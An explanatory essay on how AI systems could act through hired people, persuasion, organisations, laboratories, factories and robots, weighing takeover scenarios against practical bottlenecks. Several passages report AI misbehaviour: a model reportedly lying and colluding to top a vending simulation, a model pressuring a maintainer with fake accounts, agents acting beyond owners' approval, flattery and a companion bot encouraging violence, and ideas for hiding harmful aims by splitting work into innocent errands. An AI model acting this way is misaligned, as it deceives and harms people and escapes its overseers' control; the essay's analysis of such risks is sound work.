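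To hire people, an AI agent needs an account and money. Krook (2026) points out in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* that a user has to supply the card details or the login. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent*, written by an Iranian lawyer who signed up as a worker, reports that the site pays through ordinary cards and bank transfers. An agent working for its owner therefore has what it needs from the start. An agent acting against its owner's wishes would have to misuse the owner's money or find some elsewhere, and card and bank payments leave records.

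Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected all 303 public listings on the site on 20 February. Of these, 99 (33%) were posted through channels meant for software rather than through the web page. The share of automated listings could be higher, because a program can operate a web page, or lower, because a person can use the software channels. Some accounts look automated, including one that posted 20 listings, typically 28 seconds apart. The share from software channels fell to 24% after the first week.

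The researchers sorted the listings they considered abusive into six kinds, including creating accounts for strangers, impersonating someone in job interviews and selling follows on social media. The six kinds add up to 35 listings, but the researchers counted 51 in a later test of screening rules, so the abusive share was either 12% or 17%. Some of these listings look harmless. Seven of the 35 asked workers to phone a public library and report back, for instance on its opening hours. The researchers also flagged an agent's request for someone to bring its owner a cold Pepsi in Barcelona.

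Seven simple screening rules would have caught all 51 listings, with one false alarm. The researchers wrote the rules after reading the listings, so the rules would probably do worse on new ones. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents, warns against generalising about the amount of abuse until somebody has repeated the measurement on other sites and over a longer period.

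RentAHuman has attracted far more workers than jobs. It reported 539,000 registered workers within two weeks, when its listings offered 12,049 places, or about one for every 45 workers. Clients had filled either 0.8% or 2.4% of those places; the study's figures are inconsistent here too. In December the home page advertised more than 787,000 profiles but did not list the number of completed jobs.

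Even the number of jobs on offer is easy to overstate. In February the home page advertised 12,049 "bounties", the site's word for paid tasks. This is exactly the total number of places across the 303 listings, and a single listing could offer 500 places for people to follow the same social media account.

Some people may also have worked without being hired or paid. One of the researchers applied for a job that involved following an Instagram page, followed it, sent a screenshot and was never accepted. Of the 37 listings marked as completed, 35 show nobody hired. Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that these clients also got the work done without hiring anyone, though some may just have changed their minds and closed the listing.

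The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* summarises how Reece Rogers, a *WIRED* reporter, spent two days on the site. No agent approached him, even at $5 an hour, so he began applying for jobs. One offered $10 to listen to a podcast and post about it, but he never heard back. An agent called Adi then offered him $110 to take flowers and marketing material to Anthropic for an AI start-up. When he hesitated, it sent him ten messages in 24 hours and also emailed him. A third job, putting up flyers, also paid nothing. Rogers tried the site when it was less than two weeks old, and his experience alone would prove little, but it fits the February figures.

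### Persuading people

An AI doesn't need money to persuade people. It has to reach someone, hold their attention, change their mind and get them to act on their new view. Recent experiments suggest that AI is very good at changing minds and that the other three steps are harder.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. Participants exchanged messages with either an AI or a human persuader and rated their views before and after. The human persuaders included ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, world championship debaters and professional fundraisers. The debaters chose their topics, prepared in advance and competed for £1,000 bonuses.

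The AI moved people's views by about 14 percentage points on average, compared with a conversation about something else. The debaters moved them 6 points less. Coaching that let the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written closed only part of the gap. The researchers then made the AI write short messages and wait before replying, as a person would.

| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds before replying | Effect compared with the unrestricted AI |
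|---|---|---|---|
| AI, unrestricted | 294 | under 1 | – |
| Debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 points lower |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | 4.1 points lower |
| AI at human speed and length | 55 | 92 | 4.2 points lower |

The restricted AI did no better than the coached debaters, so the unrestricted AI's advantage seems to come from the number of factual claims it made. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for the restricted AI. Human persuaders who made more claims also tended to be more persuasive. Accuracy mattered less, because participants mostly could not tell true claims from false ones. A persuasive AI might therefore be more like a tireless advocate with a large supply of claims than like the hypnotic manipulator in films.

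One experiment tested behaviour as well as opinion. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Those who talked to an AI gave about 21 pence more than people who had chatted about something else, and those who talked to a professional fundraiser gave about 7 pence more. The fundraisers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years, but they worked by text message and might have done better face to face.

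When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. The AI's effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested whether a chatbot could change people's opinions without their noticing. They built a chatbot and paid 3,160 American voters to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they secretly instructed some copies to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everybody. These copies could raise the subject only where it fitted naturally, and at most once in a relevant session. Another group used an unmodified chatbot for all eight weeks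 and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

The eight weeks of covert argument shifted support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by an estimated 1 percentage point, which could easily be due to chance. The single open conversation shifted it by 21 points. On a broader measure combining three questions, the covert effect was 0.034 standard deviations, only just distinguishable from zero, and the open effect was 0.36.

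The covert chatbots rarely had a chance to discuss basic income. After five weeks, only a third of their users had been in a conversation that mentioned it. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news summary and suggested economic topics on the home page. Even so, 40% of the covert group never encountered basic income.

Lack of opportunity explains only part of the difference. If the whole covert effect came from the 60% who encountered the subject, it would be 0.034 / 0.6, or about 0.06 standard deviations for each of them, which is still a sixth of the open effect. A passing remark seems much weaker than a conversation devoted to changing someone's mind. Timing also favoured the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately. If that effect faded as much as those in the other study, it would shrink from 21 points to about 3 within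 a year.

The two studies therefore agree more than their titles suggest. A chatbot that argues openly with a willing listener can shift opinions a great deal for a while, but one that hides its purpose gets few chances to persuade and makes little use of them. People also notice when a chatbot raises a subject where it does not belong. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatment, and the episode became widely known.

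Neither study tested what an AI would need to carry out a particular plan. It might need only one willing person, rather than a shift in average opinion, and it could talk to thousands of people to find one. But agreeing with an argument for basic income is much easier than doing something risky for a stranger. The donation experiment came closest to testing action, though participants were only giving away part of a pound they had just received.

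An AI can also pressure people instead of arguing. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, a model used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer of a software project.

### Winning people's attachment

Someone who is fond of a chatbot may act on its behalf without hearing any argument for doing so. The person uses it for months, comes to value its companionship, learns that somebody plans to change it or switch it off, and tries to prevent this. The chatbot needs a manner consistent enough for people to miss it, and enough devoted users for their complaints to matter to the company that runs it.

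OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, in August 2025, partly to replace it with a model that flattered users a little less. Many users demanded its return, which surprised some OpenAI researchers, according to Yudkowsky and Soares. The company restored it for paying customers within days and retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026, so the protests may have delayed its removal by about six months.

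Yudkowsky and Soares stress that GPT-4o was not trying to build a loyal following and had only flattered people by reflex. They suggest that a clever AI that did try would achieve far more. This is plausible, but the protests are limited evidence for it. Users were asking for a product they enjoyed, and complaining to a company takes little effort. Nobody knows how many of them would have spent a lot of money, broken a law or taken instructions from the model. Users might also feel differently about a chatbot if they learned it had been cultivating them for a purpose.

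Familiarity by itself does not seem to make people easy to influence. During the first four weeks of the basic income study, users' average trust in the chatbot rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale, yet the covert arguments that followed barely changed their views. The study is a weak test, though, because people used the research chatbot to plan trips, and few of them are likely to have thought of it as a friend.

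Krook describes a much more serious case. In December 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail, who was mentally ill, entered the grounds of a royal residence with a crossbow, intending to kill the Queen. He had told his Replika chatbot companion about the plan, and it had called the idea "very wise" and assured him he could do it. Chail was arrested in the grounds. The judge found that the chatbot's encouragement had contributed to his actions.

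The plan was Chail's own, and nothing suggests that the chatbot had any aim beyond agreeing with him. The case shows that a companion program can strengthen a vulnerable person's resolve, but not that it could choose a task and find someone to carry it out.

### Receiving authority from an organisation

An AI can get people to act without charming them or arguing with them if an organisation has put it in charge of something. The organisation gives the AI a job, a budget and access to its accounts. Suppliers fill the AI's orders and staff follow its instructions because the organisation backs them. If the owners are satisfied, they may give it more to run. An ordinary company already has everything this requires, including a bank account, a legal identity and staff who are used to doing what head office asks.

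In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI systems, tested this on a small scale by having the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office (Anthropic, *Project Vend*). The shop was a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The instructions, quoted in Willison's *Project Vend*, told the model that it owned a vending machine, should make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The model could search the web, keep notes, message customers and set prices.

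In the first phase, the shopkeeper, which staff called Claudius, lost money and had what The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* calls an identity crisis. Employees also talked it into selling them tungsten cubes at a tiny fraction of their value, the reverse of the usual worry that AI will manipulate people.

The second phase used newer models and better tools, including software for keeping customer records. Anthropic reports that Claudius largely stopped having loss-making weeks as the phase went on. Claudius still made legal mistakes, and customers could still manipulate it. It is unclear from the results how much the models contributed and how much the tools did. The customers were Anthropic employees, so they may have been keener than most customers to trick Claudius and more forgiving when it went wrong.

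By then Claudius was running a second machine in San Francisco and shops in New York and London. Anthropic says it expanded because employees in other cities felt left out. The expansion was not a reward for good results. An AI can therefore gain responsibilities because people enjoy having it around, before anyone has shown that it does the job well.

Newer models have done better at a simulated version of the job. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs an imaginary vending business for a year and is scored on its final bank balance. GPT-6 Astra leads with an average of about $15,500 over five runs, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with about $11,200. A simulation cannot show how real suppliers, employees or courts would respond.

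Profit can also be a misleading reason to give an AI more responsibility. According to a Drudge Retort post, *AI Got Downright Ruthless When Told to Run a Vending Machine* (2026), TechCrunch reported that Opus 5 had "lied and colluded" its way to the top of the ranking, which it led in July 2026. An owner who looked only at the bank balance would have seen a reason to expand the business.

Organisations can limit how much they let an AI control. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents bought and sold things for the company's staff. One employee allowed an agent to spend up to $5 on a present for itself, and it offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls. In the "race" ending of *AI 2027*, the government and the armed forces come to trust an AI completely. Project Vend shows that people will put an AI in charge of real money while it is still making elementary mistakes, but it gives no reason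 to expect that a government would trust an AI completely.

### Refusal, reporting and human clients

Sceptics can point out that an AI has little control over the people it relies on. They can turn down the job, do it badly, take the money and disappear, or go to the police. When Rogers hesitated over the flowers, the agent could only send more messages.

An AI could protect itself against unreliable workers by hiring several people for each task, but this would make a report more likely. Suppose that each person has a 2% chance of noticing something wrong and telling somebody. The chance that at least one of 50 people does so is

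1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 0.64

or 64%. The 2% is only an illustration, and the true figure would depend on how suspicious the work looked. The JURIST commentary argues that an agent could divide a harmful project into errands that each seem innocent and give them to people who never learn of one another. Workers would then have little reason to refuse or report anything. Screening rules that judge one listing at a time would probably miss the pattern too, although the site itself could compare all the listings from one account.

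Most jobs on RentAHuman also seem to come from people. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 779 listings from 31 May, all but one from RentAHuman. According to the sites' own labels, humans posted 676 and agents or bots posted 72, with 31 unclear. The 72 came from only 20 account names. Clients had already cancelled 404 of the 779 listings. Two rival sites were almost empty.

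Those labels probably undercount agents. In February, 300 of the 303 listings were labelled "human", including all 99 that had come through the software channels. But agents often post listings on behalf of human clients. The Pepsi was for the agent's owner, and the flowers were for a start-up that wanted publicity.

Mehta and Deshkumar found direct evidence of people using automation for abuse, but only suggestive evidence of agents going beyond what their owners had approved. For example, a coding assistant advertised software jobs, possibly without the programmer's knowledge. The human owner is a real safeguard when they read each listing before the agent posts it, but a much weaker one when they set a broad goal, hand over a credit card and look only at the result.

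## How AI can act through machines

An AI that directly controls equipment, such as a pump, avoids the main weakness of working through people, because the people it hires can refuse the job or call the police. But it needs a connection to the machine and the credentials to use it, and the machine can do only what its builders designed it to do.

An office heating system shows how text becomes a physical effect. A language model writes that the room should be warmer. Software around the model turns this into a command, such as "set the temperature to 20 degrees". A controller, a small computer inside the heating system, checks that the command is within its limits and opens a valve. A thermometer measures the result, and the model uses the reading to decide what to do next. The sequence is much the same for a robot arm.

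*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* keeps the model, the software around it and the equipment separate, because progress in one is little evidence of progress in the others. A strong model may not be allowed to control any equipment, even though a weak one may have the passwords to a whole building. Physical mistakes are also harder to undo, since a cracked pipe can't be restored from a backup. Sensors also drift, liquids spill and parts wear out.

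### Software that already runs equipment

Power stations, waterworks and factories rely on operational technology, the computers and controllers that run physical processes. An AI can gain control of these systems if their owner connects it to them or if it breaks in.

Companies started connecting AI to heavy equipment years before ChatGPT. In 2018 Google let a system from its subsidiary DeepMind adjust the cooling in its data centres. Every five minutes the system read the sensors and chose new settings. Local controllers checked each setting against safety limits, and operators could take back control at any time. Google reported average energy savings of about 30%. The system did only one job and was not a language model, but Google's decision shows that a company will let AI control machinery when doing so saves money.

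The best recent evidence about AI breaking into computer networks comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), those two OpenAI models compromised the network without human help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the number of runs as 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

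The test conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards meant to stop them from helping with attacks. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also points out that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra extra access at the start. The test is therefore weak evidence of what a member of the public could do with the released version, or of how the models would fare against defenders who respond.

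### From the office network to the power plant

Zero Energy simulates an enterprise network, the kind that handles a company's email, files and accounts. An intruder who controls this kind of network at a power company can read its invoices but might not be able to control its turbines.

Companies usually keep operational technology on a separate network, with few, tightly restricted connections to the office network. The equipment may also be decades old and specific to one manufacturer, and its settings make sense only to someone who understands the process. An intruder who could open any valve in a plant would still have to know what each valve does. Some protections don't depend on software. A relief valve opens when the pressure is too high, regardless of any command from a computer, and staff can operate much of the equipment by hand.

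None of this makes a plant safe from AI. Another AISI simulation, Cooling Tower, includes industrial controls. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reports that the Anthropic model failed to complete it. The model got stuck in the office part of the network, so its failure doesn't show how well it would have handled the controls. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of the same model completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. Both tests also gave the model network access at the start and had no active defenders.

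Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown intruder used Anthropic and OpenAI models in a real attack on several Mexican government organisations. *AI in the Breach*, by the industrial security firm Dragos, describes a significant compromise of a municipal water utility's office network, followed by an attempt on its operational technology. That attempt failed, according to Cybersecurity Dive. But a person was directing the attack, and the models were older than those that solved Zero Energy, so this one failure is weak evidence that the next attempt will fail.

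Human attackers have already disrupted physical infrastructure by breaking into computers. In December 2015 intruders cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. The power companies restored it within hours, largely by sending crews to operate the substations by hand. In 2021 criminals reached the office computers of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, but are not known to have reached the pipeline's controls. The company shut the pipeline down as a precaution, and filling stations across the south-eastern United States ran out of petrol. An intruder can therefore cause physical disruption without controlling any machinery.

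In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre forecast in *Cyber chief* that AI-powered attacks would hit the country's critical infrastructure within two years. The centre blamed years of "tech on the cheap" for leaving old weaknesses that AI can find. This is a much smaller claim than that a superintelligence could take over the power supply and keep it. Interrupting a service for a day is easier than running it for months against the wishes of its staff, and an AI that depends on electricity would need the plant to keep working.

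### Automated laboratories

Computers already control much of the equipment in a modern biology laboratory. A liquid handler dispenses tiny volumes of liquid into plastic plates, a robotic arm moves the plates, and a plate reader measures the results. When a language model is in charge, the work repeats in a loop, with the model using the results of each experiment to plan the next.

1. The model proposes a set of experiments.
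2. Software translates them into steps for each instrument.
3. The instruments mix, heat and measure the samples.
4. The model reads the measurements and proposes the next set.

Laboratory instruments often come from different manufacturers and cannot exchange data, so laboratories spend weeks or months connecting them. In August 2026 Anthropic released a preview of the Model Hardware Standard, which the company says cuts this to hours or minutes. The standard uses two kinds of simple commands for every device, "read" (such as getting the temperature) and "write" (such as setting the temperature). Laboratory staff add facts that an AI could not learn from the device's code, such as the weight of a robot arm. The software then produces a reference file for the AI that lists what the device can measure, what it can change and which safety limits apply.

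A language model is too slow to supervise every movement of a fast machine, but it can write a program to control one. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude adjusted a laser, looked through a camera to see where the beam had gone, and tried again. It then used what it had learned to write an ordinary program that could align the laser with a single command, without the model reasoning about each step.

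The AI mainly needs a device with a programming interface, which many older instruments lack, and the laboratory's permission to use it. People also have to keep the machines supplied with samples and chemicals.

In one of the largest published cases, from February 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5 designed experiments on making a protein without living cells, and the automated laboratory of the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks carried them out. Over six rounds, they tested more than 36,000 mixtures and reduced the cost of producing the protein by 40% compared with the best earlier result. The machines did nearly all the repetitive work, while people chose the goal, handled the chemicals and helped improve the laboratory procedures. The result applies to one protein and one production method.

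Anthropic's partners report smaller projects. Carnegie Mellon University ran experiments on how the effect of a substance changes with the dose, about three times as fast as before. At QuEra, which builds quantum computers, an AI agent wrote a controller for lasers that must stay at a very precise frequency. When a laser loses that frequency, the controller recovers it 99.3% of the time without human help. If each attempt has the same independent chance of success, the probability of getting through 100 recoveries without needing a person is

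0.993^100 ≈ 0.50

or about even. A laboratory that runs day and night would still need somebody on call.

At the drug company Genentech, protein samples foamed and caused errors, which Claude treated as software bugs until the researchers explained that the problem was physical. Anthropic attributes such mistakes to Claude learning about the physical world through text and images, and says Claude still needs expert oversight. Anthropic and its partners supplied all these results, and they had an interest in choosing successful projects.

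Independent research supports the same caution. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* describes a 2025 study of AI systems operating an atomic-force microscope, which maps a surface by feeling it with a very fine tip. Systems that were good at answering questions about the subject were not reliably good at the laboratory work. They also sometimes departed from their instructions, a behavior the researchers called "sleepwalking".

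Carrying out an experiment correctly also doesn't guarantee the right conclusion. A-Lab, an automated laboratory, made headlines for producing new inorganic materials. Its robots mixed and heated the powders, but scientists still had to establish what the robots had made. In January 2026, the lab's researchers corrected their paper, revising claims about how new the materials were and whether the syntheses had worked.

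These cases show AI planning real experiments within limits that people set. Some people go further and argue that a superintelligence could use such laboratories to invent a powerful technology before anyone understood what it was doing. Nobody has demonstrated this, and the AI would have to choose its own goal and hide the purpose of its work from the people who own and fund the laboratories.

### Factories and made-to-order parts

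A computer-controlled cutting machine starts from a drawing of the finished part. Software works out the cutter's path, and the machine's controller converts that path into motor movements. A 3D printer works similarly but adds material in layers. An AI that can produce a valid design file can therefore determine the shape of a metal part without understanding much about motors. Someone still has to load the right metal and fit the right tool.

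Factories can run with very few people. The Japanese manufacturer Fanuc has for years used robots to build other robots, reportedly for up to 30 days at a time without supervision. Engineers planned those production lines for a known product. Switching a line to a different product requires new tools, new parts and usually weeks of adjustment, so control of a car factory's computers would not be enough to make it produce anything else.

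Anthropic's standard is also meant for factories, and Forlini (2026) describes the aim as robotic arms and assembly lines that share a language. There is less evidence for factories than for laboratories. Doosan Robotics is testing the standard on robot arms for quality checks, and Universal Robots plans to support it, but neither had published production results when Anthropic announced the preview.

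Made-to-order manufacturing is much easier for an AI to use, because the AI does not have to own a machine or gain access to the factory's computers. Many firms accept a design through a website, quote a price, make the part and post it to the customer. The AI needs an account, a means of payment and a delivery address, and its order looks like any other.

But the manufacturer only delivers parts. Somebody has to assemble them and find out why the first version doesn't work, so the AI again has to hire or persuade people. The manufacturer can also question an odd design or decline the job. Yudkowsky has argued that a superintelligence could order the components of an entirely new technology from suppliers who did not know what they were making. The ordering is easy to believe, since companies routinely buy parts this way. The argument's weak point is the design, which would have to work after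 very few physical tests, or the AI would have to keep reordering and testing without attracting attention.

### How a robot follows an instruction

Factory robots have traditionally repeated movements that an engineer programmed. A newer kind of software, the vision-language-action model, lets a robot act on camera images and instructions given in ordinary words. Google DeepMind introduced a well-known example, RT-2, in 2023.

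Language models handle text as short pieces called tokens. RT-2 represents a robot's movements as tokens too. The model takes in a picture of the table and an instruction such as "put the apple in the bowl". It then produces tokens that stand for a small change in the position and angle of the robot's hand and for how far to open the gripper. The robot makes that movement, the camera takes a new picture, and the cycle repeats between one and five times a second.

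RT-2 learned which movements suit which scenes from recordings of robots at work, and it learned what things are from pictures and text on the web. When researchers asked for the "extinct animal", it picked up a toy dinosaur, although it had not learned that phrase from the robot recordings. It could apply the recorded movements to new objects, but it did not learn new movements from the web, so it could not learn to tie a knot by reading about knots.

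Robot recordings are scarce compared with text, because somebody usually has to operate a robot to make them. OpenVLA, an openly available model, learned from 970,000 of them. Meta's V-JEPA 2 needed much less robot data. It first learned how scenes tend to change from more than a million hours of ordinary video, and then learned how a robot's movements change them from under 62 hours of robot video. It predicts the results of several possible movements and chooses the one whose predicted result is closest to a picture of the goal.

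Robots still fail at unfamiliar tasks far more often than a factory would accept. Google DeepMind reported that its RT-2 model succeeded 62% of the time in a large set of trials with new objects, backgrounds and surroundings, compared with 32% for its predecessor. In 2025 Meta reported that V-JEPA 2 succeeded 65% to 80% of the time when it picked up and placed new objects in laboratories it had not trained in. The two companies' tests differed, so the figures do not measure progress from RT-2 to V-JEPA 2. Both models are too old to show the best that robots can do in December 2026.

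Even a robot with an 80% chance of completing each movement in a job will complete five in a row only about a third of the time. It can sometimes pick up an object it has dropped and try again, but not if the object broke.

Most of these models also only turn the current picture and instruction into the next few movements, while a person or another program chooses the job and decides when to stop. To direct a robot, an AI would have to take the role of that other program. Even with an excellent plan, it would be limited by what the robot's hands can do, and the robot would still need to be charged, switched on and in the right place.

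### How many robots there are

The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, counted about 4.66 million industrial robots in use worldwide in 2024. Most are arms fixed to a factory floor, often behind a safety fence. Counting drones, self-driving cars and household machines such as vacuum cleaners as robots gives a much larger total. Humanoid robots are rare. The research firm Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 in 2025, compared with the 542,000 industrial robots that factories installed in 2024.

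Self-driving cars are probably the most capable robots that ordinary people encounter. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, was providing more than 400,000 rides a week in early 2026. Passengers can use their accounts to choose a destination but not to control the steering. An AI with a customer account could therefore send a car to an address, but it would need far deeper access to make the car drive dangerously.

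### Fleets that share software

Robots from one manufacturer often run the same software, so a hostile government, or an AI acting on its own, might exploit a shared weakness to give many robots new instructions at once, rather than slowly taking control of them one at a time. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, warns that millions of robots may be "a software update away" from serving an adversary. Its worst cases involve coordinated attacks on infrastructure across the United States.

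The main concern is a future combination of an AI that can do any intellectual task and robots that can move around and handle objects skilfully. With enough computing power on board, a robot could continue to act intelligently after its owner cut its internet connection.

Vermeer and colleagues also say robots will probably do more good than harm in most settings, and that existing best practices for such machines could reduce the risk "if properly applied". Common examples include accepting only updates that carry the manufacturer's digital signature, trying each update on a few machines first, and fitting a stop button that works whatever the software does. Proper application can't be assumed, because Vermeer and colleagues expect the robots to far outnumber the officials responsible for overseeing them.

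The report also recommends favouring specialised robots over general ones and banning the most dangerous combinations of abilities. An update can change how a robot uses its body, but it cannot add body parts, such as legs on a welding arm. Specialisation is hard to encourage commercially because a robot that can do many jobs is worth more to its owner. Vermeer and colleagues find few, if any, restrictions without an economic cost.

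No one has shown an AI redirecting a large fleet, but many cars in one fleet have already failed at the same time without an attack. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out the traffic lights, and many Waymo cars stopped in the streets. The cars could handle junctions without working lights, but they sometimes asked staff to confirm that it was safe to proceed, and so many asked at once that the answers came late. Waymo suspended the service and then fixed the problem by updating the software across the fleet. This ability to update every car at once is also what worries RAND.

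### Ordinary machines and their owners

The machines that an AI could use in 2026 are mostly pumps, cooling systems, laboratory instruments, factory arms and cars, rather than the humanoid army that audiences have learned to expect from films. Each machine has an owner who expects it to do a particular job, locks or passwords that limit who can use it, and a crew that repairs it when it breaks.

A machine's owners are a real obstacle to an AI using it secretly. A laboratory manager may ask why the machine used so much of an expensive chemical overnight, and a technician who finds a robot in the wrong place can switch it off. Owners are much less of an obstacle when the AI is doing work they asked for. Google's engineers gave DeepMind's system control of data centre cooling because it did the job better, and an owner who relies on such a system may check it less often.

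Asking a person for approval helps only if the AI asks before it does something irreversible. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* points out that asking afterwards merely notifies the person. For laboratory equipment, the review recommends limits built into the device and an emergency stop that does not depend on the model. The airlock in *2001* that works without HAL is a similar safeguard.

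## What slows any route, and what a full account must state

Owners and passwords protect particular machines, but other obstacles would slow an AI down no matter which people or machines it used or how intelligent it was.

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei, who runs Anthropic, explains these obstacles with an idea from economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots, so hiring more pilots hardly helps once it has run out of planes. Amodei thinks intelligence has diminishing returns in the same way. Once there is plenty of it, something else becomes the limit, which might be the speed of the outside world, a lack of data, a system too chaotic to predict, people's laws and habits, or physics itself.

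Amodei imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works at 10 to 100 times human speed. He rejects both the idea that it would transform the world within days and the idea that it would add very little. He expects limits other than intelligence to hold it back at first, but less as it finds ways around them. He also expects AI to help build better AI, but thinks this will matter less than people imagine because the improved AI will face the same limits. Amodei calls all of this guesswork. One reader asked how anyone could be confident that a given bottleneck has no way around it.

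### Experiments take time

Growing cells or waiting for a chemical reaction can take days or weeks. Animal experiments can take months, and trials in people often take years. Amodei adds that scientists often need the result of one experiment before they can design the next.

Suppose a ten-year project consists of six years of thinking and four years of waiting for experiments. An AI that thinks a hundred times as fast as people would cut the six years to about three weeks. The whole project would then take

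4 + 6/100 = 4.06 years

so it would finish about two and a half times as fast, not a hundred times. However fast the AI thought, it could not get below four years without changing the experiments.

An AI might well speed up research by running independent experiments at the same time, choosing more informative ones or inventing a quicker method. Amodei estimates that more than half of all progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique. He thinks that many of these discoveries don't depend on one another, and that enough talent could make them ten times as frequent. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. This suggests that they lacked insight rather than laboratory time. But such cases are easy to pick out in hindsight,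 and other discoveries had to wait for equipment that did not yet exist.

Simulation could replace some experiments. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI, argues that a million fast AIs could design a rocket sooner than any human team, but somebody would still have to build and test it. He says every simulation leaves something out, and only a physical test can show whether the omission matters. A supplier might also deliver a part that doesn't match its specification. One of his readers replied that engineers build skyscrapers to new designs without first seeing prototypes collapse.

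The skyscraper example works because engineers have a long record of how steel and concrete behave, which they would lack for an entirely new technology. The reader's better point was that an AI would only need to reduce testing to the point where people could not react in time. Nobody can say in general how few tests that is.

In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2017), Sotala argues that an AI could also learn a great deal from existing records. Chess players spend more time predicting the moves in published grandmaster games than playing live opponents. Sotala thinks an AI could master mathematics and software security in a similar way, and study human behaviour from the vast online record of it. Physics would probably still require new experiments.

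Scientists' experience in 2026 suggests that testing is becoming the bottleneck. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain in *AI in Science*, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. Gamble (2026) reports in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* that nearly half of them had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, and quotes Codreanu as saying that the tasks AI may not yet be good at still hold back discovery. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that AI was helping less in the laboratory.

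A backlog of ideas can grow without science slowing down. A scientist who tests as many ideas as before but thinks of twice as many will have a longer backlog, and may also have better ideas to choose from. The survey answers are also self-reported, and most of the researchers who ran the survey work for Google, which sells AI.

*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) examined how 1,819 academic scientists used ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's messages. Of those who answered a survey, 98% expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. They had all enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for researchers, so they were probably more enthusiastic than most scientists.

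### Materials, energy and factories must exist

The Effective Altruism Forum essay that backed AlphaZero against the world's grandmasters is mainly about what a superintelligence could not do. Its author argues that any AI would have to obey conservation of energy, so it would need equipment to collect energy from a source such as the sun, and wires or fuel to carry it to where it was needed. The author therefore expects a superintelligence to build kinds of power stations that people have at least considered. If someone asked it for a fusion power station, it would have to run imperfect simulations, choose experiments and improve the design step by step, as human engineers do.

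The author's evidence comes from chess. AlphaZero taught itself the game in less than a day and rediscovered openings that people had played for centuries. It found no secret shortcut to victory, and experts can follow most of its moves. The author also expected a grandmaster to beat AlphaZero reliably if it started without its queen. Engines trained for odds games have since made that prediction doubtful, at least in fast games.

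A reader replied that Go programs had departed further from human play. If machines can improve on people only slightly in a simple game but much more in a richer one, they might improve on people enormously in the real world, which is far richer than either. That is a large extrapolation from a few board games, but physical laws leave a lot of room for invention. Someone in 1700 who knew that energy is conserved could not have deduced the jet engine from that law or ruled it out.

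An AI could order parts from existing manufacturers, but it would have to wait its turn like any other customer. If a factory needs six weeks to make a part, designing the part faster does not shorten those six weeks.

### Some systems are too chaotic to predict

In a chaotic system, small errors in the initial measurements grow exponentially. Suppose the error doubles every fixed period. If the initial error is *e* and a forecast becomes useless once the error reaches *L*, the forecast lasts for

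n = log₂(L / e)

periods. Measuring a thousand times as accurately divides *e* by 1,000 and adds log₂(1,000) periods. That is about 10, because doubling something ten times multiplies it by 1,024.

If errors double every two days, making the initial measurements a thousand times more accurate extends the forecast by about 20 days. Another thousandfold improvement adds only 20 more. Extra computing power cannot make up for a poor initial measurement. Amodei gives the example of three bodies moving under one another's gravity, and expects even a very powerful AI to predict such systems only slightly further ahead than people can.

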